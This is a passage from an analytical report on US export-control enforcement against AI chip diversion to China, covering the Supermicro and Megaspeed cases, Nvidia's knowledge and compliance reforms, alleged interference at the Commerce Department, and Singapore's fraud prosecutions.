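No chip designer or server maker is publicly known to have been penalized because an independent buyer diverted its AI chips. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) listed their successes against chip smuggling and cited an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export cases, but they named no penalty of this kind. Hao Global, the Houston company that pleaded guilty, was the smuggler, not a supplier deceived by one.

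Supermicro is not a defendant in the criminal case, but BIS could bring a civil case under strict liability. If BIS proved that the $510 million of servers in the indictment were illegal exports by Supermicro, the maximum penalty would be about $1.02 billion. Supermicro could argue that it was deceived, but Cadence pleaded guilty even though its compliance team was also unaware of the violations. US courts can convict a company of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, and Supermicro received the revenue from these sales.

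Cadence had warnings in its own credit files and its executives' emails for years. The public allegations against Supermicro's people, by contrast, describe forged end-user records and dummy servers, which suggest that the company had controls that someone had to get around. Much would depend on what other managers saw, which is not public.

Nvidia faces no known charge either, including from the inquiry into its sales to Megaspeed. It continued to list Supermicro as a partner after the indictment, and Supermicro told investors in May 2026 that the partnership was growing, according to Warren's letter of 1 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee.

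### What boards have to oversee

Warren also asked in that letter whether Nvidia's audit committee, the directors who supervise its accounts and controls, considered diversion a material legal risk, and whether it had arranged an independent evaluation of the compliance programme. She requested the records the committee had received to support executives' claims that there was "no evidence" of diversion. Some of her evidence was weak because it came from Culper Research, a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall. Culper alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026.

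Her questions about oversight are close to those a shareholder would have to ask in court. Nvidia and Supermicro are both incorporated in Delaware. Under the line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach these duties, but they have to show bad faith, and most such suits fail. A board that discussed the Supermicro indictment and ordered a review would probably be safe even if it reached a poor decision, but it would be at greater risk of liability if it had never put the subject on its agenda.

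Investors can also sue over misleading public statements. To win a suit over Huang's claim that there was "no evidence of diversion," they would have to show, among other things, that the claim was false when he made it and that he knew this or was reckless about it. The records Warren requested would also be relevant to such a suit.

### Lenient enforcement or deceived companies

One reading of this record is that the authorities are lenient with large sellers. Smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, and no big American supplier of them has paid a penalty. BIS fined Applied Materials and Seagate but suspended their denial orders, which would have hurt them far more. Even a fine of twice the profit may not deter much. If a company expected a one-in-four chance of being fined, its expected fine would be half the profit, so it would still come out ahead on average.

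The other explanation is that the sellers of AI chips were deceived, while the companies that paid penalties knew or should have known whom they were supplying. This accounts for most of the difference between the cases. It also fits the size of Applied Materials' penalty, which is hard to reconcile with general leniency. But it applies only to companies that had no warning, and Supermicro had one when its auditors found the servers in storage.

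It is too early to conclude much from the lack of penalties so far, because these cases take years. BIS announced the Applied Materials and Cadence settlements about three years and seven months after the last violation in each. With the same delay, a penalty for the alleged Supermicro diversions of spring 2025 would come in late 2028. Enforcement has been strict when a company knew who its customer was, and the Cadence case shows that a sales office's knowledge can be enough. The only guide to cases where an outside buyer deceived the seller is the TSMC matter, which is unresolved. A server maker therefore cannot tell whether an honest failure to see through a customer would bring no penalty or one of twice the value of the sale.

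## The Megaspeed case: what the seller knew and when

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, is the largest case so far in which the supplier's knowledge is in dispute. Between 2023 and late 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and reporters could not match all of it to the company's data centres. US prosecutors now allege that smugglers diverted servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed denies breaking any law and is not a defendant, and no court has ruled on whether it diverted chips. Nvidia made Megaspeed a partner in 2023 and stopped selling to it in June 2025, so the central question is what Nvidia and its resellers learned between those dates.

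### How Megaspeed became a large buyer

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In 2023, about five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold the Singapore business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, known as Alice Huang. She had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

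In November 2023 she sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by James Tan, a Singaporean. Four days later Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The US licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China took effect the same month. A genuine sale to Tan would have lawfully put Megaspeed outside that requirement, but if Tan was holding the company for somebody in China, its later purchases may have needed licences from the start.

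Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Early in 2024 it set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which began receiving Nvidia hardware in late June. Speedmatrix received about $1 billion worth in the first three months and roughly another $1 billion over the following nine, in more than 200 shipments. Bloomberg's larger total of $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips, includes Indonesian imports and runs to November 2025.

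Most of the Malaysian shipments came from Aivres Systems, a California server supplier, rather than directly from Nvidia. The data firm WireScreen identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company. As the exporter, Aivres had the most direct duty to check Megaspeed. But Nvidia had also dealt with Megaspeed directly, approving it as a partner and visiting its sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Megaspeed described itself as a "premier business partner of Nvidia".

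### The inquiry and the end of sales

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). The New York Times reports that a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, a visit the statement leaves out. Nvidia hardware there was still in boxes, which worried officials because a buyer can show servers to an inspector and ship them elsewhere afterwards. Three unnamed people familiar with the inspection said that US officials then told Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia of their concerns, and that the officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

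In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It is unclear from the joint statement whether Nvidia stopped selling before or after the check. The statement is the government's account, issued amid allegations of interference in the inquiry, but Jensen Huang has since explained the June decision to the Senate without disputing its date.

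By October 2025, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months, but its public comments that month did not say so. A spokesman told the *Times* that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed that week and "found no evidence of diversion", and described it as "a small commercial cloud, like many other companies throughout the world". Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but gave no reason. A few days later, a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) said that Megaspeed "stopped ordering from Nvidia", which is a natural reading of Nvidia's comments but omits Nvidia's refusal to sell. Nvidia may have kept quiet to avoid disturbing a criminal investigation. That would explain why it did not mention the listing, but not why it went on vouching for the company.

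### The missing 50,000 chips

Nvidia reportedly catalogued about 86,000 chips during its site checks, 50,000 fewer than the customs total. At the average price in the customs data, about $34,000 a chip, the missing chips would be worth $1.7 billion. Yet Nvidia told Bloomberg that all the chips were accounted for, according to Thairath Online. The count and Nvidia's statement can both be true only if the customs total is too high or Nvidia did not mean every chip Megaspeed had imported.

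The customs total could be too high because it adds Malaysian imports to Indonesian ones. Megaspeed operates in both countries, so a server that went to Malaysia and then to Indonesia might be counted twice. Double counting could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, 50,000 of the 86,000 chips would have had to make that journey.

Researchers could also have miscounted the chips in each shipment. The *Times* reproduced the main fields of one record, from 27 June 2024, which list a value of $25.4 million and describe servers containing H800s but don't give the number of chips. Researchers using such records have to infer that number from the price or the server model. However, the total value of the purchases suggests that the error is not enormous. If Megaspeed had bought only 86,000 chips for $4.6 billion, it would have paid about $53,000 for each, compared with roughly $31,000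 in the Supermicro case. This comparison does not rule out a miscount, because Nvidia's newest systems, which fill a whole rack, cost more per chip, and some of the money may have been spent on networking equipment.

Some chips may have been in transit or in storage when Nvidia's staff counted, perhaps because a data centre was waiting for power. But a company that had so little cash two years earlier would find it hard to hold $1.7 billion of unused stock.

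Megaspeed could also have sold or lent some of the chips to other companies in the region. Until November 2026, this would usually not have needed a US licence if the new user was neither Chinese-owned nor otherwise restricted. This is perhaps the best innocent explanation, because the chips would be missing from Megaspeed's sites without having gone to China. Megaspeed could prove it with invoices and serial numbers. When Bloomberg asked about the matter, the company denied wrongdoing and referred further questions to Nvidia.

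Electricity bills would be another test. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does, 86,000 chips need about 120 megawatts and 136,000 need about 190. The real figures would be higher because more than half of the imports were newer Blackwell chips, which use more power. If Megaspeed's sites were drawing enough power for 136,000 chips, the missing chips would probably be there.

### The December 2026 indictment

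The indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 connects Megaspeed to the Supermicro case through Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors accuse him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Political Wire's *U.S. Says a Chinese CEO Diverted Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the Associated Press calling this the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling. The three defendants are all individuals.

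The headline of the U.S. Department of Justice announcement describes the amount diverted as "significant quantities", which can't be converted into a number of chips. The $2.5 billion and $510 million figures in the original indictment concern servers sold to Company-1 and should not be attributed to Megaspeed.

The servers in this indictment may also be unrelated to the 50,000 missing chips. The customs records cover hardware that entered Malaysia or Indonesia, and in Malaysia most of it came from Aivres. Servers diverted on Megaspeed's behalf could have reached China through another buyer without entering a Megaspeed data centre. Prosecutors could therefore prove their case even if the missing chips turned out to be a counting error. If some of the missing chips were in the indicted servers, Epoch AI counted them twice, because its list of known diversions has separate entries for Supermicro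 and Megaspeed.

Among suppliers, the charge matters mainly for Supermicro, because BIS could try to attribute to the company whatever Liaw and Chang knew about Megaspeed. Their knowledge would not show that Nvidia knew, since false end-user records that fooled Supermicro's compliance team would probably have fooled Nvidia too.

### What an exporter could have seen

Reporters assembled most of the evidence about Megaspeed in 2025, so the warning signs look more obvious now than they were when the orders came in. The table shows when a seller could have found each one.

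| Warning sign | When a seller could have seen it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new company, split off from a Chinese group | Before the first sale | Most AI cloud companies are new, and 7Road had sold it |
| Ownership through one man's shell company | November 2023 | Many businesses use holding companies |
| $5.7 million in cash before billions in purchases | During 2024, from its accounts | Lenders or large tenants paid |
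| A supplier linked to the Chinese group Inspur | June 2024 | Aivres could lawfully trade in Nvidia's chips |
| Orders for H800s, a model made for China | June 2024 | Leftover stock that nobody could now send to China |
| About $1 billion in purchases in three months | Summer 2024 | Strong demand for rented chips |
| Hardware still in boxes | After the September 2024 visit | An unfinished data centre |
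| Reluctance to let visitors see some boxes | By June 2025 | A tenant's confidentiality |

Several of these signs are weak on their own. New AI cloud companies commonly borrow against their chips and rental contracts to buy far more hardware than they could pay for in cash. Megaspeed also had a plausible source of income, because it rented chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and US rules then allowed such rentals. A large tenant could have paid in advance. An exporter that asked where the money came from might therefore have been told of a legal source, but it would also have learned how much the business depended on Chinese customers.

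Ownership is a stronger sign. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed's owner was a company headquartered outside China with no Chinese shareholders. That establishes who held the shares, but not who supplied the money or gave the orders. Nvidia appointed Megaspeed a partner four days after the ownership change, so it must have either vetted the new owner very quickly or done its vetting before the sale. Vetting before the sale would be reasonable if Nvidia knew about Tan and examined him. If it examined only the previous owner, it approved a company that had since changed hands.

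Outsiders still have not established who ultimately controls Megaspeed. C4ADS, which specialises in tracing hidden ownership, concluded in September 2026 only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. A seller could not have been expected to prove more in 2023, but sellers can turn down a customer without proof, and they can ask for bank records and ownership documents that researchers cannot demand.

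Nvidia also had information about who was running the company. Megaspeed's corporate filings stopped listing Alice Huang as managing director after eight months and listed Tan, who lives in Shanghai, as director. But Huang still met Nvidia executives in Taipei in June 2024 and May 2025, and US investigators interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Nvidia could see that it was dealing with someone other than the listed director, although founders often keep control without a formal post.

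A visit to the registered address would have raised more questions. Speedmatrix's address in the shipping records was a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign above it. *Times* reporters went there in September 2025 and found nobody. At Megaspeed's Singapore office they found two employees, including a human resources manager who said that most of the directors were in China and seldom came. By then Megaspeed had stopped receiving chips and Alice Huang had left, so the offices may well have been busier a year earlier. The shopfront is harder to explain, because Speedmatrix was using that address when it received $25.4 million of servers.

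Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the *Times* that Megaspeed had raised "many red flags" and that the risk of supplying it was hard to justify. Nvidia officials said it had raised none. For the early purchases, the disagreement is partly about how to read BIS's guidance. BIS did not publish its warning signs for AI chips until May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Before that, sellers had to rely on the general list.

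During a visit in September 2024, a US official found unopened boxes at Megaspeed's data centre. If US officials told Nvidia soon afterwards, Nvidia had a specific government warning about a named customer from then on. Roughly half of the $2 billion in Malaysian shipments came after the visit, as did most or all of the Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began to ship in volume only around the end of 2024. By Bloomberg's figures, more than half of everything Megaspeed imported probably arrived after the visit.

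### Nvidia's defence

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Jensen Huang (2026) defended Nvidia on the basis that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He acknowledged that recent press reports had raised further questions, and said Nvidia was still investigating and would cooperate with any government inquiry.

That defence covers only Huang's own belief, and the employees who vetted Megaspeed or heard from US officials may have believed something else. His broader assurance to the Senate about Nvidia's customers depends on who counts as a customer. Where Aivres sold the servers, Nvidia's direct customer was Aivres, and Nvidia could have had no doubts about Aivres but serious doubts about the company Aivres was supplying.

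At the hearing, Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said that during inspections Nvidia's staff had got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as Mollman reports. This counts in Nvidia's favour, because its staff noticed a warning sign and the company acted on it. It also shows that by June 2025 Nvidia was suspicious enough to give up a customer that Morgan Stanley expected to buy as much as $3.2 billion worth of its computers over the next year. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the reassurances Nvidia gave that October, unless later visits had resolved the concern about the boxes, which one would expect Nvidia to mention.

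Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public with his earlier denials. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said it would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents and correspondence. Those records matter more than Huang's recollection because they should show which Nvidia employees heard about the boxes and when.

The Associated Press, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that Huang was having an affair with Alice Huang. This matters for export compliance because employees may hesitate to refuse a customer whose head is close to their chief executive. Huang testified that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that his affairs had brought turmoil to Nvidia. He denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He said he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that the US government had never warned him about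 her.

No published account shows that he intervened in a decision about Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company while she was still running it. Nvidia's board reinstated him unanimously on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board said it was confident, based on information from the US government, that he posed no national security risk. That reason does not address whether the compliance staff had been free to say no.

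### Nvidia's reforms

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Huang also told the Senate that the chief security officer would now report directly to him and that Nvidia had deployed tracking software to help detect smuggling.

In 2023, an intelligence team could have done much of what reporters did with company registers and commercial trade data two years later. The board committee could help with warnings like the one in September 2024 if staff have to pass them on. Directors who received such a warning would find it hard to let sales continue without an explanation.

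Huang did not say whether the chief compliance officer can stop a sale when the sales department objects, or whether that officer reports to him or to the board committee. With a customer like Megaspeed, reporting to the board would be much safer. He also did not say how far the new checks would apply to sales by resellers such as Aivres.

The reforms are not evidence that the old system broke the law. US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later precautions to prove earlier fault, partly because allowing it would discourage companies from taking precautions. But the reforms will make it harder for Nvidia to claim ignorance in future.

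### What each test of knowledge would show

If the law required actual knowledge, Nvidia would probably not be liable on the public evidence. No published document shows that an Nvidia employee knew chips were going from Megaspeed to China. The staff who thought Megaspeed was keeping them away from certain boxes had only a suspicion, and US officials who had investigated for longer also lacked conclusive evidence. Under this test, a buyer whose ownership papers were in order could keep ordering until somebody caught it shipping chips to China.

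Under a "reason to know" test, awareness of a high probability of a violation would be enough. BIS would first have to prove that a violation had occurred or was about to occur. The result would then depend on the date of each sale. The case against Nvidia looks weak for sales before September 2024. There were warning signs, but Nvidia investigated the ownership, visited the sites and got answers that could have been true. The quality of those checks can be criticised, but carelessness does not count as knowledge under the current definition.

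The case is stronger for sales between September 2024 and June 2025, if the unnamed sources are right that US officials told Nvidia of their concerns. Nvidia would then have had to resolve those concerns before supplying more chips, but shipments continued for about nine months. Continuing to ship could amount to conscious disregard, unless Nvidia inspected the boxes, matched the serial numbers to its sales and received a credible explanation for the delay. After June 2025 Nvidia was no longer selling to Megaspeed, so its main legal risk would be in servicing chips it knew had been diverted.

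The same test applies to Aivres, but fewer facts are public for or against it. As the exporter, Aivres also faces a risk that does not depend on what it knew. If investigators establish that Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent was really in China, the shipments from Los Angeles to Malaysia needed licences, even if every server is still running in Malaysia.

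## How the United States and the transit countries enforce the controls

Exporters usually start by checking a new buyer against the US government's published lists. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to one of these, the Entity List, as Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months, but suppliers that relied on the list had no official warning until then.

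### BIS's budget, officers and end-use checks

BIS is a small agency for its workload. In June 2025 CNAS put its annual budget at $191 million, with about $55 million of that for enforcing controls on every kind of product. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on new controls on Russia and on AI chips since 2022. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, an increase of 64%. CNAS argued that better enforcement would pay for itself through fines, and the $252.5 million penalty on Applied Materials was larger than the agency's 2025 budget.

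BIS posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates, and each covers several countries. In 2025 it reportedly had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary alone received more than 200 shipments in a year, almost one every working day, so one officer could have inspected only a small fraction of the region's trade.

The officers' main tool is the end-use check, which takes two forms. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer before BIS decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, the official visits after delivery, compares the equipment and serial numbers with the export papers, and asks what the goods are for. BIS completed well over a thousand checks a year worldwide in the early 2020s, but that total covers all controlled goods and does not show how many checks involved AI chips.

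American officials have no power to search premises abroad, so they need the company's consent and usually the host government's. The check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). That day, Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang and impounded her passport, which BIS could not have done.

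If BIS cannot confirm that a foreign company is genuine, however, it can restrict the company's future supply by adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exporting to the company harder. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS starts this process when a host government has prevented a check for 60 days, and starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. An honest data centre can therefore lose its supply because its government refuses to cooperate.

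Scheduling an inspection in advance also gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case illustrates. Even a genuine inspection establishes only where the machines were that day. An exporter may not hear about an unfavourable check unless BIS tells the exporter or lists the inspected company.

### Hidden trackers

US authorities have also put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities do this only with selected shipments under investigation. Five people in the server supply chain also knew about the trackers, which are typically hidden in the packaging of servers from makers such as Dell and Supermicro. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the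 packaging and inside the servers. Investigators have used trackers on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, for decades, but Reuters could not establish how often they have used them on AI chips.

The trackers inside the servers are probably the most useful. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a logistics company repacked the machines in plain boxes and would have thrown away any tracker in the original packaging. A signal from Shenzhen is much better evidence of diversion than a missing serial number in Malaysia. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before they track it, so trackers are more useful for proving a scheme than for discovering one.

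Secret tracking can also work against the exporter's own diligence. The five supply-chain sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where. If the manufacturer does not know either, it may keep supplying a buyer the government already suspects. The government may not warn the manufacturer, because a warning could lead it to cancel the order and end the operation. The manufacturer would then have a good argument that it lacked knowledge, but it could still be strictly liable for an unlicensed export.

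### Alleged interference at the Commerce Department

Since November 2026, current and former officials, nearly all unnamed, have alleged that senior people at the Commerce Department held back investigations into chip smuggling. No court or inspector has made a finding on these allegations.

The first allegation concerns Megaspeed. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 9 November that the department's investigators were months into their inquiry when it suddenly stopped late in 2025. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a timeline compiled from press reports and official documents, gives more detail. An unnamed official alleges that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the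 under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and the case moved there.

This account is weaker evidence of interference than the headline suggests. Agencies often stand aside when prosecutors take over a case, so that two sets of investigators don't alert suspects or collect conflicting statements. A careful official would also write the instruction that Kessler reportedly wrote, though Kessler might have written it because the staff had put the contact on record. The claim that he gave permission rests on an unnamed official's recollection of what Nvidia's lawyer said. The emails would help settle the matter, since they should show whether Nvidia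 was offering information or asking BIS to drop something.

The second allegation is broader and would be more serious if true. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that investigators turned to the FBI because cases had "died inside Commerce". Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) says that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025 because of interference from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and others. In CBS News' earlier *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. A request from prosecutors could explain a pause in one case but is unlikely to explain pauses in dozens.

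A Commerce spokesperson said in response to the November report that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had followed proper procedure. In their joint statement that month, the Departments of Commerce and Justice pointed to 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those charges make a complete halt in enforcement unlikely. But the Justice Department brings the prosecutions, so the figure is also compatible with CBS's account that Commerce investigators were taking their leads to the FBI. Annual counts of the cases BIS opened, closed and referred would be better evidence, but Commerce has not published them.

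Lutnick is due to give senators a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December, and has said he looks forward to "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). The interview will be held behind closed doors, and he agreed to it only after Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, threatened a subpoena (Lotz, 2026, *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that something had gone "badly wrong" at the department. A White House official said that President Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). Trump himself had been less definite on 16 November, when he said that Lutnick "might have delayed it", apparently referring to action against Megaspeed.

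The evidence for the delay in listing Megaspeed does not depend on unnamed sources. The government can have good reason to wait, because listing a company alerts it to the investigation. But Megaspeed knew about the investigation by June 2025, when American agents interviewed its chief executive. After that, secrecy could have protected only other parts of the investigation, such as inquiries into suspects who did not know they were under suspicion.

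If senior officials did block cases, the United States failed at the part of diligence that companies can't do themselves. Unlike a server maker, BIS can subpoena a buyer's bank, compare the buyer's orders across competing suppliers, and warn every exporter at once. Even so, a company that had its own evidence of diversion could not use BIS's inaction as an excuse.

### Licensed sales to companies on a Pentagon list

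The controversy over licences is different because the buyers were openly Chinese, so the sales needed no deception. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of licence applications by Nvidia and AMD, the second-largest American designer of AI chips. The companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

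According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These 272,000 chips are 31% of the 879,868 approved. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four companies are on the Defense Department's list of companies that it alleges have links to China's military.

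The approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, each of which has at least the computing power of an H100. If most were these two models, BIS approved more computing power in about six months than had been smuggled in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. Nvidia has since reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, equivalent to about 77,000 chips at the prices in the Supermicro case. The company says it has stopped shipping H200s there. One analyst attributed the low sales to Beijing, which had not authorised the imports.

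Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals raised the question of whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". BIS replied that several agencies take part in these decisions and that Congress had also received information on denials. Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, which doesn't look like automatic approval.

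Some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. But Tencent, which received the largest approval, had already been on the list since January 2025. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying American chips, so the approvals were not illegal. They show that BIS accepted a risk it knew about, or at least could have looked up.

Two smaller companies in the records, Maginfra and New Matrix, are more relevant to diversion. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named both, and he called them fake companies and suspected "smuggling fronts". According to press reports, both had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions. Neither replied to CNBC's questions. It is not clear that BIS approved chips for either company, and Mast's criticism of BIS was conditional.

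The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in all their applications. That may be right for Tencent, which has so much use for the chips that it has little reason to resell them, but it does not fit a buyer with an empty office. If BIS relied on these ratings, it was trusting exporters without enough scrutiny, much as careless exporters do with their customers.

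### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors can still charge people who lie to obtain controlled goods, as they have done in their main chip case.

The case began with an anonymous tip that servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, were going from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps onwards. Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that five people and six companies faced charges by mid-November 2026. No verdict has been reported.

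| Accused | Position | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud and fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 charges over two companies' alleged money laundering |

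Three of the six companies belong to the Aperia Group, and the other three are Luxuriate Your Life, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Chua (2026) describes the alleged lies in *Nvidia chips case*. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly conspired to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life employed him and would keep the servers and lease them out.

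According to police, Superphi and NJ Global Financial acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. If the servers held Nvidia's AI chips, they would be worth roughly $250 million at the prices in the American cases, well over half of the $390 million that prosecutors linked to the case in 2025. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that Shi's charges are for allegedly consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that Wei faces 11 charges and allegedly used more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy a house. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison.

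Prosecutors who charge fraud do not have to prove that any server reached China, which is the hardest part of a smuggling case. If Aperia planned to sell the servers but told Dell that it would use them itself, its statement was false even if every server is still in Singapore or Malaysia.

End-user certificates therefore also have a use that critics tend to overlook. They will not stop a determined liar, but they make the lie an offence in a country that would not punish the export itself. Singapore would have had much less to prosecute if Dell, Supermicro and Asus had never asked who would use the servers.

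Under this approach, prosecutors depend heavily on the supplier for emails, forms and witnesses. Their case could be harder to prove if someone at the supplier knew the truth, since the defence could argue that the company was not deceived. Nobody has publicly alleged such knowledge in the case of the Aperia orders, but US prosecutors allege it for Supermicro's sales to another Southeast Asian buyer.

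### Singapore's requests for American help

Singapore's separate investigation of Megaspeed has run into this problem. Since February 2025, police have been examining whether servers that companies under investigation bought and exported through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that Supermicro had "provided limited cooperation". Police and prosecutors asked the US authorities for help with the company on 7 July 2025. From September, police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Singapore says it has received "limited information or assistance".

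Supermicro says it cooperated, but Singapore disputes this, according to *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026). When Garekar asked for a response for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026), the FBI did not reply, the State Department had nothing to add, and the Justice Department referred only to its March indictment. That indictment suggests a possible reason for the silence, since prosecutors were building a secret case against Supermicro's own people and US law restricts what they can disclose from a grand jury. This explanation is weaker for the months since March, when the charges became public.

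Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from returning to Singapore. She left the same day. Six other people remain under investigation, and none of them has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Singapore could not fully check the declarations using only its own files, though better American records might not have changed the result.

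The ministry also says that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed at the check in June 2025. That contradicts The New York Times' unnamed sources, who said that US officials had told both Singapore and Nvidia of their concerns after the September 2024 visit. Both accounts may be honest if an American official spoke to a different agency or did not name the company. But if the sources were wrong about Singapore, they may also have been wrong about Nvidia, which would weaken the case that Nvidia had reason to know.

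### Malaysia's permit and Taiwan's export law

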